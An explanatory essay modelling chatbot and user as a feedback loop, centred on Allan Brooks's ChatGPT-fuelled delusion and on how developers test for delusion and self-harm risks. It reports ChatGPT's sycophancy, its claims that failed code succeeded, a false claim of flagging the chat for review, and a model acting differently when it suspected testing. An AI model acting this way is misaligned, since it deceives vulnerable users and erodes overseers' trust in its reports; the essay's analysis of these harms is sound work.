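# Modeling Human and Chatbot as a Single Feedback System

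## How a chatbot and its user influence each other

A chatbot is a conversational product that runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. When a person talks with a chatbot, its replies depend on what the person has written and affect what the person writes next. Engineers call this a feedback system. Its behaviour can differ from that of either part. For example, a microphone and a loudspeaker each work well alone, but they can produce a loud howl when they are too close together.

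Most safety claims about chatbots concern single replies, such as that a chatbot will refuse to explain how to make a poison. Others concern conversational safety properties, such as "does not strengthen a user's false beliefs". Nobody can check this property by reading one reply, because it concerns what happens to a person over many replies. People disagree about what such a property belongs to. Some attribute it to the model, which a company trains and can correct. Others focus on the user, since most people use the same chatbots without coming to harm. One could also hold that the property belongs only to the two together. The answer affects what a company should test before a release and whom a court should hold responsible when a conversation goes badly wrong.

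### The Brooks case

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi in simple terms after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. Over the next three weeks Brooks came to believe, falsely, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, that it could break the encryption protecting the world's payments, and that he had a duty to warn the authorities. The New York Times obtained the full record of the conversation, which covers 300 hours over 21 days and contains about 90,000 words from Brooks and more than a million from ChatGPT. Its article also ran in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

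The conversation escalated in small steps. Brooks remarked that current methods looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT replied that this was "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, places the turning point there, where the tone shifts from accurate to flattering. At midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely crazy" and listed people who had changed the world without a formal degree. Within a week he had bought a subscription and named the chatbot Lawrence. He asked for proof, and ChatGPT wrote some programs. When these failed, it reported success anyway, including against standard encryption. The conversation therefore turned to warning people that encryption was broken, and Brooks sent messages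 drafted by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency and other bodies. Almost nobody answered, and ChatGPT described the silence as a sign of how serious the findings were.

Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. But he was asking in the same conversation that had produced the belief. Describing the whole affair from the beginning to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally freed him from the belief. Gemini replied that the chance of it being true was "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

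Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later went through the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that ChatGPT's messages were repeatedly flagged by OpenAI's own safety classifiers, programs that label a message as showing or not showing some trait. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) reproduces Adler's chart. In one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, the classifiers flagged 90.9% for affirming the user's uniqueness, 85.9% for unwavering agreement and 83.2% for over-validation. Adler's caption adds that the rate varies by conversation, which press accounts such as Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* leave out. The figures show that ChatGPT's replies were extremely agreeable,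 but they cover only its half of the exchange, and we can't tell from them what Brooks would have come to believe if the replies had been less agreeable.

Brooks's lawyers blame the design of ChatGPT. They argue that he had used it for almost two years without trouble, and that it then changed, becoming more flattering and gaining a memory of past chats. But Brooks was also skipping meals, sleeping little, and using more cannabis than usual. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the newspaper, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, denies that cannabis played a part, and the therapist he began seeing that July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

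The complaint quotes ChatGPT's own explanation: "it became a feedback loop, and I didn't break it when I should have." The description is apt, but it is poor evidence, because a chatbot produces accounts of its own conduct in the same way as its other replies. After the illusion broke, ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, and Adler confirmed with the company that ChatGPT has no such ability. Adler's diagnosis is more useful. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he suspects a combination of product design, the model's tendencies, the way some people interact with it, and the support that companies provide. OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has since improved how the product responds to people in distress. National Law Review's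 *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February 2026 order coordinating twelve cases, in which plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs.

### What goes into a reply

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far, called the context, to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the context and starts again. In a chat, the context normally begins with the company's instructions and whatever the chatbot's memory has stored about the user, followed by the earlier messages from both sides and then the new one. The model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set in training, stay the same throughout a conversation, so any change in the chatbot's behaviour must come through the context.

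A user's claims and the chatbot's earlier replies both stay in the context, so both affect later replies. The influence of a user's false belief is called belief mirroring, and the influence of the chatbot's own replies is called self-influence. After a dozen replies praising a theory, more praise is the natural continuation. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever scene is under way. By the second week of Brooks's story, a reply telling him to get some sleep and talk to a friend would not have fit the scene.

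In a small experiment, the newspaper's reporters gave excerpts from the transcript, each of fewer than 20 messages, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation they were given. In one excerpt, Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day. Both chatbots confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Yet when Brooks himself had presented the same ideas to Gemini in a first message, it told him they were almost certainly false. The comparison is imperfect because the reporters used a version for software developers, which may have differed from the one Brooks used at work, and because Brooks asked Gemini to judge his ideas, while the excerpts showed a joint project already under way. Even so, one probably can't say whether Gemini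 feeds delusions without considering what the conversation had contained up to that point.

Opening a new chat does not always clear the context either. In February 2025 OpenAI released a memory feature, on by default, that carries information from one chat to the next, so a fresh chat is "actually not fresh", as Toner told the newspaper.

The same two kinds of influence act on the user. What the chatbot writes can strengthen the belief that the user brings to the next message, which is called belief reinforcement. The user also carries over their own earlier conclusions and may well keep thinking about them away from the computer. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the chat logs of people who showed delusional thinking, and found that influence in both directions described the logs much better than influence from the user alone.

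### Why training on approval closes a loop

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, in any manner. Companies turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company can learn what users like from sources such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply.

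Users sometimes prefer answers that serve them badly, and training on their ratings can teach a model to give such answers. Suppose a user claims to have found a flaw in the theory of relativity. One reply explains the user's mistake and another calls the idea promising. If slightly more people reward the second reply, reinforcement learning will push the model towards that kind of answer on every similar prompt, though no one at the company chose this. The resulting habit of agreeing with users or praising them regardless of the truth is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which preference models, programs that stand in for human raters during training, often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over accurate ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large analysis of real conversations, found higher approval ratings where there was more potential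 for what it calls disempowerment, which includes the validation of persecution stories and grandiose identities. It found the severe forms in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. OpenAI thinks that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably added to the sycophancy of an update it withdrew in April 2025.

Users rate replies, the company uses the ratings to adjust the model, and the adjusted model writes the replies that users rate next. This feedback loop can bias the ratings. If a chatbot has been raising a user's confidence for two weeks, the user is likely to approve of the next reply that raises it further, so the company is partly measuring an effect of its own product. An outside reviewer who had not seen the earlier conversations might rate the same reply quite differently.

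### Three speeds of feedback

The fastest feedback loop completes once per exchange of messages, which takes seconds or minutes. The model's weights stay fixed, the context grows, and each reply slightly shifts the user's mood and confidence.

A slower loop runs over weeks of use, as the chatbot's memory fills up and the user rearranges their life around the conversation. Brooks had trusted ChatGPT with recipes and advice on his divorce long before he trusted it with mathematics. According to his complaint, he came to spend more than ten hours a day on it and began to withdraw from his family. When his brother suggested that he might be manic, ChatGPT dismissed the doubt as coming from someone who "wasn't here for the whole process". A user who accepts an explanation like that will give less weight to the next objection from a relative. Morrin et al. (2026), in *JMIR Mental Health*, likewise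 treat the mental health risk of chatbot use as developing over time.

Retraining is slower still, taking weeks or months. It draws on the reactions of many users and changes the chatbot for everyone, including people who have never rated a response.

The slow loops affect the quick exchange of messages. Retraining changes how readily the chatbot agrees, and weeks of use change how much weight the user gives to its agreement. A remedy for one loop can therefore leave another in place. Starting a fresh chat with memory switched off interrupts the exchange of messages, but the user still holds last week's convictions and can restore the old context in a paragraph. Retraining a model to flatter less does not directly change a user's habit of consulting it late at night.

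### A model with two variables

A small model illustrates the arithmetic of the turn-by-turn loop. The numbers below are invented and chosen only to be easy to work with.

Let *h* stand for how strongly the user's latest message endorses a false belief, and *c* for how strongly the chatbot's latest reply does. Zero means no endorsement, and a negative value means arguing against the belief. Nothing here requires the chatbot to believe anything. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a study of chatbots and mental illness, uses words such as "belief" for a chatbot merely as shorthand for its capacity to play the part of someone who has beliefs, and *c* is in that spirit a measure of text. Each turn follows two rules:

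next *h* = *a*·*h* + *b*·*c*

next *c* = *d*·*c* + *e*·*h*

The user's self-influence, *a*, is the share of the user's endorsement that carries over to the next message if the chatbot contributes nothing. Belief reinforcement, *b*, is the chatbot's effect on the user. The chatbot's self-influence is *d*, and belief mirroring, *e*, is the user's effect on the chatbot.

Take all four numbers to be zero or more, with *a* and *d* below 1, so that each party's endorsement would fade if the other added nothing. Now hold the chatbot at a constant level *c*. Each turn it adds *b*·*c* to the user's endorsement, and a fraction *a* of what was already there survives, so the total approaches *b*·*c*·(1 + *a* + *a*² + …), which equals *b*·*c*/(1−*a*). By the same reasoning, a user who holds steady at *h* brings the chatbot to *e*·*h*/(1−*d*). One full trip round the circle, with all its after-effects,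 therefore multiplies a disturbance by

loop gain = *b*·*e* / ((1−*a*)(1−*d*)).

If the loop gain is below 1, meaning that *b*·*e* is smaller than (1−*a*)(1−*d*), each trip returns less than it started with and the belief dies out. Above 1 the belief grows. The loop gain is not the growth per turn, because one full trip with its after-effects takes many turns. After the first few turns, *h* and *c* both change by a steady factor each turn:

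factor per turn = ½ · [*a* + *d* + √((*a*−*d*)² + 4·*b*·*e*)].

Under the stated conditions this factor passes 1 exactly when the loop gain does.

For example, two users might talk to the same chatbot, which has *d* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.4. User A has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3. User B holds on to ideas more firmly (*a* = 0.8) and gives more weight to what the chatbot says (*b* = 0.45). For A, the loop gain is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, and the belief eventually shrinks to 0.9 times its previous value each turn. For B, the loop gain is 0.18/0.10 = 1.8, and the belief eventually grows to 1.1 times its previous value each turn. If both users start at 1 and the chatbot starts at 0, by the twentieth turn A is at about 0.07 and B is at about 4.5.

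This is hard to see in the opening turns. B's endorsement goes 1, 0.80, 0.82, 0.89, 0.98, 1.07, so it falls at first and takes five turns to pass its starting point. The chatbot's first reply has a strength of 0.4 with either user, so a test that scored only first replies would give the same result for the conversation that calms down and the one that escalates.

With a chatbot that mirrors less (*e* = 0.1) and the same B, the loop gain falls to 0.45, and B's belief shrinks each turn to about 0.91 times its previous value.

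User C is a harder case, with *a* = 1.05 and *b* = 0.45. C's belief grows by 5% a turn without any help, as a worry may when a person keeps turning it over. The loop gain formula does not apply, because the sum 1 + *a* + *a*² + … has no limit. A neutral chatbot, with *e* = 0, leaves C's belief growing by a factor of 1.05 a turn. Only a chatbot that pushes back can calm C, and it must disagree strongly enough that *e* is below about −0.056. At *e* = −0.1 the factor is 0.95. Even then, C's endorsement rises to 1.06 before it turns and takes five turns to drop below where it began, so somebody who stopped the test after two turns would wrongly conclude that pushing back had failed.

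| User and chatbot (*d* = 0.5 throughout) | *a* | *b* | *e* | Loop gain | Factor per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mirroring chatbot | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| B, mirroring chatbot | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| B, chatbot that mirrors less | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| C, neutral chatbot | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0 | undefined | 1.05 |
| C, chatbot that pushes back | 1.05 | 0.45 | −0.1 | undefined | 0.95 |

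This table gives some support to each of the three views. The view that safety depends on the model is supported by B's two rows, where the user stays the same and a change to the chatbot turns growth into decline. A company can make that change once for every user, whereas nobody can retrain the users. The view that safety depends on the user is supported by A and B, who talked to the same chatbot though only B got into trouble, and by C, who was escalating with a chatbot that endorsed nothing. The case for treating the pair as the source of the problem rests on B's first row. With a neutral chatbot, B's belief would fade by a factor of 0.8 each turn, and the chatbot's endorsement would fade by half each turn if B stopped reinforcing it. Growth occurs only when the two interact, and because it depends on the product of *b* and *e*, there is no sensible way to divide it into a share for each.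 B would also have been safe with the original chatbot if B had trusted it somewhat less, with *b* below 0.25, so the arithmetic doesn't settle which of these numbers should be changed.

### What the small model leaves out

In the two-variable model a growing belief grows for ever, and real confidence stops at certainty. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, build in a limit. They measure the user's belief as log-odds, *H*, the natural logarithm of the probability of the delusional interpretation divided by the probability of the objective one. At *H* = 0 the user is undecided. The feedback gain, *G*, is the product of an "echo gain", for how much the chatbot reflects the user's belief back, and a "flattery gain", for how strongly the user responds to this. For a user with no prior leaning either way, the belief changes at the rate

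d*H*/d*t* = *G*·*H* − 2*r*·sinh *H*,

where *r* is the rate at which such a user would switch between the two interpretations if left alone. Near zero, sinh *H* is almost equal to *H*, so feedback wins if *G* is greater than 2*r*. Further out, sinh *H* grows exponentially and overtakes any fixed gain, and the belief comes to rest. With *r* = 0.5 and *G* = 2 it rests at log-odds of about 2.2, a confidence of roughly 90%. There is a matching resting point at −2.2. The same loop can lock a user into the objective view, and which of the two it reinforces depends on which way the user was leaning when it took hold.

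Chance can produce that lean. Ghosh and colleagues add random variation to the information the chatbot retrieves and run their equation 50 times from starting points within 0.05 of undecided. Some runs end in the delusional state and others in the objective one. This is a reason for caution with any single transcript, including Brooks's, because on another day the same person and chatbot might have talked about pi without ending up in the delusional state.

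Outside evidence enters their model as a steady push against the delusional view, and a strong enough push dislodges a settled belief, as Gemini's verdict did for Brooks. But the push has to be independent of the user's belief. If the chatbot selects true facts that favour what the user already believes, the evidence becomes another source of gain. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) examines the same danger with a different kind of model. Ghosh and colleagues do not fit their equations to chat logs. They also simplify by having the chatbot respond only to the user's present belief, whereas in the two-variable model the chatbot's own earlier replies also influence it.

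The two-variable model leaves out other people, who can damp a loop or join it. Brooks's brother tried to damp his. Brooks's best friend of 20 years saw screenshots of the conversation, wrote back "You might be onto something!" and was drawn into the delusion along with several others.

The four numbers can also change over time. A user's trust may rise with every apparent success, which raises *b*, and lost sleep may raise *a*. Mirroring varies even within one chatbot. In a 2026 study quoted on the software developer Willison's weblog, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A single value of *e* for a chatbot would be an average over subjects, so it would not fit a user who talks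 mostly about one of them.

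## The view that safety belongs to the model

A company that wants fewer conversations like Brooks's can retrain its model but not its users. In October 2025 OpenAI said that retraining GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had cut the responses that fell short of its standards for mental health conversations by an estimated 65% in recent traffic. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's comparison of the old and new versions on difficult test conversations. Compliant responses rose from 27% to 92% where users showed signs of psychosis, mania or other severe symptoms, from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. A change in the users over the same period seems unlikely to explain such a jump.

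Models also behave differently with the same users, at least when those users are simulated. Transluce, an independent research lab, found in August 2026 that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of test conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report a 38.6-point spread among ten models in how consistently they avoided harmful behaviour.

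One might object that a conversation needs two parties, so a claim about conversations can't be a claim about one of them. But many ordinary properties of objects involve something else. A bridge rated for 10 tonnes collapses only under a load, and whether it does depends partly on the load. The rating still belongs to the bridge, because it covers every vehicle up to 10 tonnes. A conversational safety property can take the same form. Let *U* be a population of users, and let harm(*M*, *u*) be the expected harm when user *u* talks with model *M*. Consider the claim:

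for every *u* in *U*, harm(*M*, *u*) ≤ *ε*.

It concerns no particular user. Once somebody has fixed *U* and the limit *ε*, its truth depends only on *M*.

This argument is limited, because one could equally fix a set of models, ask whether a given person stays safe with all of them, and call that a property of the person. Control favours the model, because the company chooses the training and can withdraw a version that behaves badly, whereas Brooks, three weeks in, was in no position to manage the risk. Placing safety in the model also gives a court or regulator one party to hold responsible. If safety belonged only to the pair, a company could answer every complaint by blaming the user.

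### What developers test

Developers largely act on this view. With each major model they publish a system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, OpenAI explains that it runs its difficult test prompts without the product's other safeguards "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar".

OpenAI's separate tests for emotional reliance and for delusion, psychosis and mania date from an OpenAI card of October 2025. The standard tests give the model a fixed conversation and grade only its final response. The newer "dynamic" tests use a simulated user, whose next message depends on what the model has just written, and OpenAI reports the share of all the model's messages that comply with its policies. The August card has these results:

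| Compliant messages | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

OpenAI considers only GPT-5.6 Sol's drop in performance on self-harm statistically significant. But when OpenAI tried the model in live use, it saw no increase in undesirable responses in any of the three areas, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. One possible reason is that the simulated users are deliberately adversarial and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its earlier models had handled badly. Both results could then be right, because they would come from different populations of users.

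A per-message score is also hard to turn into a claim about conversations. Suppose each test conversation contains 20 replies and 98.1% of replies comply, so the average conversation contains 0.38 violations. If all the violations fall in a few conversations that go wrong from start to finish, about 98% of conversations are clean. If no conversation has more than one violation, only 62% are clean. For someone worried about delusional spirals, the first pattern may well be worse.

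The next major card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Two cards from October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), keep the simulated conversations and add MentalHealthBench, which the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies, which left a gap in knowledge about ordinary conversations on stress or difficult relationships. The gap matters for spirals because they can begin without an emergency, as Brooks's did with a question about pi.

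Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn tests side by side, and the results can differ widely. In results published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single requests that carried a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and the newer Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In longer conversations the same two models scored 56% and 86%, a gap of 30 points instead of 1.4. Anthropic also had its models continue real conversations that older models had begun, which is harder because the older models' replies are already in the context. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. In automated audits for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions, the 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1.

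Progress since then has been uneven. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed somewhat in discussions of suicide and self-harm. In July it found Claude Opus 5 about level with its predecessor on user wellbeing. Anthropic's September card describes mixed results for Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns. Anthropic dealt with most of the June problems by changing the system prompt, the instructions that its Claude app places at the start of each conversation, while it worked on a fix in training. The new prompt made the chatbot safer without changing the model, so a company that built a different product on the same model would have had to write its own instructions.

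The product layer may not add much safety in general, though. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with the versions they sell to developers. Apart from banners offering crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer.

These results apply to ordinary use only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, during general audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a concrete choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

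### Context that the model cannot see

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attacked the assumption behind such testing in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email urges its recipient to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation raises the same problem, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying the setting in which people will use the model. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model, for example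 in email scanners.

They do not think that work on models is useless. They make an exception for content that is harmful in any setting, such as sexual images of children, and they expect their argument to apply less strongly to problems such as accidents and bias. They think the opposite view persists because it would be convenient if it were true. Companies could establish before a release that a model was safe, and would be liable only if its safety guarantees failed. That may be why people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

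That May, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepting some of their points and rejecting others. His title means that the model is sometimes a sensible place for a safety measure. He argues that other measures belong in the surrounding system or the setting, and that blanket statements do not help with the choice, which takes case-by-case judgement.

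This claim is more modest than the title suggests, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of it, since they also want models to refuse to produce abuse imagery. They and O'Keefe disagree partly about which question to ask. Airbags prevent some road deaths, even though road deaths depend on drivers, roads and weather. Similarly, O'Keefe gives a good reason to work on the model, but this doesn't settle what safety depends on.

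### Users who mean no harm

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they set aside the problem nearest to Brooks's, people relying too much on flawed models for legal or medical advice. They say it makes sense to study models to understand those harms. Their central argument depends on the fact that makes a request harmful being outside the conversation, and often on the user having a reason to hide it. In a delusional spiral, much of the evidence is in the conversation. ChatGPT's context included Brooks's remark about not eating and his many requests for a reality check.

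Often the right reply doesn't depend on the missing facts either. A recruiter in a manic episode, a novelist and a mathematician might each ask whether a home-made formula breaks standard encryption, and the accurate answer to all three is that it almost certainly does not. Training a model to answer this way hardly affects other users, whereas a model trained to refuse to write emails would be useless in an office.

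There are also fewer defences after the model has replied. A scanner can stop a phishing email before it reaches the victim, but in a delusional spiral the reply goes directly to the victim. Relatives may notice, as Brooks's brother did, but only later and only if the user tells them.

Some of the argument does carry over. A request for help with a story about suicide may come from a writer or from somebody describing their own plans. Transluce found that recent models remain willing to help with such writing even when the details suggest that the user is the subject. Users may never mention other relevant facts, such as how little they are sleeping or whether a doctor has just changed their medication. Warning signs can also be spread over weeks of conversations that each seem innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that judging an account on hundreds of queries is easier than judging each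 query as it comes. OpenAI has built something similar for its own products. It tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations with hidden signs of self-harm or violence, both with and without "safety context", which combines signals from several conversations. OpenAI describes this as a system-level safeguard.

### A bound for a stated population

The version of the view that survives resembles the bridge's rating. It is a limit on the model's behaviour that keeps conversations safe for every user in a stated population. In the two-variable model, a belief dies out when *b*·*e* is smaller than (1−*a*)(1−*d*). Dividing both sides by *b*(1−*d*) gives

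*e*/(1−*d*) < (1−*a*)/*b*.

The left side of the inequality depends only on the chatbot, and is the endorsement it eventually reaches with a user who holds steady at 1. The right side depends only on the user, and is the highest endorsement the user can receive before the belief starts to grow. The mirroring chatbot, with *e* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.5, has a value of 0.8. User A's limit is 1.33 and user B's is 0.44, so this chatbot is safe for A and unsafe for B. Lowering *e* to 0.1 reduces the value to 0.2, which is safe for both.

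A developer who knows that nobody in the population has *a* above 0.8 or *b* above 0.45 can therefore set a limit without knowing which user is which. With *d* at 0.5, *e* must stay below 0.22. The limit has to be based on the most susceptible user. If it were based on someone halfway between A and B, with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.375, it would be 0.40, and B's belief would grow at values of *e* well below that. A test of first replies can't check this limit, because a first reply reveals *e* but not *d*. If *d* were 0.9, even the chatbot with *e* = 0.1 would have a value of 1.0, more than twice the highest value that is safe for B.

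Engineers in older industries find this kind of guarantee hard to give. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast the "upstream" safety work of AI developers, who look at what a model can do in general, with the "downstream" work of traditional safety engineers, who assess a product where people will use it. A standard for cars allows for a "safety element out of context", a part that engineers assess independently of its use. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult, because the engineers have to analyse every possible use. For example, one type of electric motor might drive each wheel separately in one car and only the rear axle in another, and covering all the arrangements is more complex than analysing an actual design. A bound over all users of a chatbot is the same sort of assessment, and engineers have no design specifications for the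 users.

A developer also cannot leave difficult users out of a safety guarantee. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so if the share has not changed, that is about 700,000 people, and a guarantee that covered 99.9% of users could miss all of them.

The bound fails for user C, whose belief grows without any help from the chatbot. For C the right side of the inequality is (1−1.05)/0.45, or about −0.11. A neutral chatbot exceeds this, so C needs one that argues back, with *e* below −0.056. Someone who escalates like C but gives the chatbot a ninth of the weight (*b* = 0.05) needs *e* below −0.5. For someone who escalates and ignores the chatbot entirely, no value of *e* is low enough. If the population includes such a person, no model can keep every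 user's belief from growing.

A developer could instead promise that the chatbot adds nothing to a false belief. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this type of comparison, which they call marginal risk, for decisions about releasing models. A neutral chatbot meets this standard for everyone, including C, who gets worse regardless. For B, the standard is stricter than the bound, because a chatbot with *e* = 0.1 satisfies the bound but makes B's belief fade more slowly than a neutral chatbot would.

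The developer could instead make the chatbot argue back. But *e* applies to whatever the user endorses, so a chatbot with *e* = −0.1 for everyone would resist a real discovery as readily as a delusion. To argue back only where it helps, the chatbot would have to tell false beliefs from true ones, which depends at least partly on what the model knows. It would also have to tell C from B, and the objection about missing context applies here too. Rising conviction can look much the same in a chat whether it is fed by the chatbot's replies, as with B, or by the user's own brooding, as with C.

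## The view that the harm starts with the user

User C, whose belief grows even when the chatbot endorses nothing, is a simplified picture of someone developing psychosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality in which people may have delusions, hear voices or speak in a disorganised way. It existed long before computers. On the view that the harm starts with the user, most people in the reported cases would have become unwell anyway, and the chatbot only influenced what their delusions were about.

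In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) state this view most clearly. "AI psychosis" is the popular name for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Carlbring and Andersson call it "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology", because people with psychosis have always built books, films and new inventions into their delusions.

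### Old delusions with new content

The history of delusions supports this view. The basic themes, such as persecution and grandeur, hardly change, and the details come from whatever surrounds the patient. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) traces this pattern back to 1810 and the case of a London patient who believed that a gang was controlling minds with a machine called an air loom. At one American hospital, delusions about syphilis were common in the early 1900s, about Germans in the Second World War, and about Communists in the Cold War. In Slovenia, more patients believed that an outside force was controlling them after radio and television became widespread.

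Digital technology has entered delusions in the same way. Of 201 patients with delusions at a Los Angeles day programme between 2016 and 2024, 104 had delusions that involved new technology, such as hacked phones or hidden cameras. The odds of having such a delusion were about 15% higher with each later year of admission. But everyone in the programme already had a psychotic disorder, so we can't tell from these figures whether technology made anyone ill.

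People also tend to blame new inventions. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes the psychologist Amy Orben, who warned in 2020 of "a never-ending Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which researchers take up each new worry without learning from the last. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) notes that Socrates worried about writing and people in the sixteenth century worried about the printing press. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of newspaper stories, but past false alarms don't show that the next one is false.

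Carlbring and Andersson concede a more specific weakness in the comparison with radio: "Books and films do not converse." In the two-variable model, a radio has *e* = 0, because a broadcast doesn't change with what the listener believes. With radio, only C's belief keeps growing, whereas a mirroring chatbot also makes B's grow. We can therefore learn a good deal about C, but almost nothing about B, from a century of experience with radio. Carlbring and Andersson don't conclude that chatbots are harmless, and they want developers to detect signs of psychosis and to stop chatbots from agreeing with improbable beliefs.

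### What OpenAI argues in court

OpenAI has made a similar argument in court, in a case about suicide rather than delusion. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, alleges that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that Raine told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also attributed the harm, "in whole or in part", to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, since its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting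 Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

Raine's history matters, because a chatbot can't have started suicidal thoughts that came years before it, though it could still have made them worse. But OpenAI's evidence for that history is what Raine told ChatGPT, so the warning was in the conversation. OpenAI's use of the word "unforeseeable" is also hard to defend, since the company estimated in October 2025, after his death, that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer put that at 1.2 million people.

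A user's illness can also be part of a claim against the chatbot's maker, as it is in a July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that the plaintiff has bipolar disorder and had shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, which he says drove him deeper into them. Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that its models encourage users to seek help in the real world.

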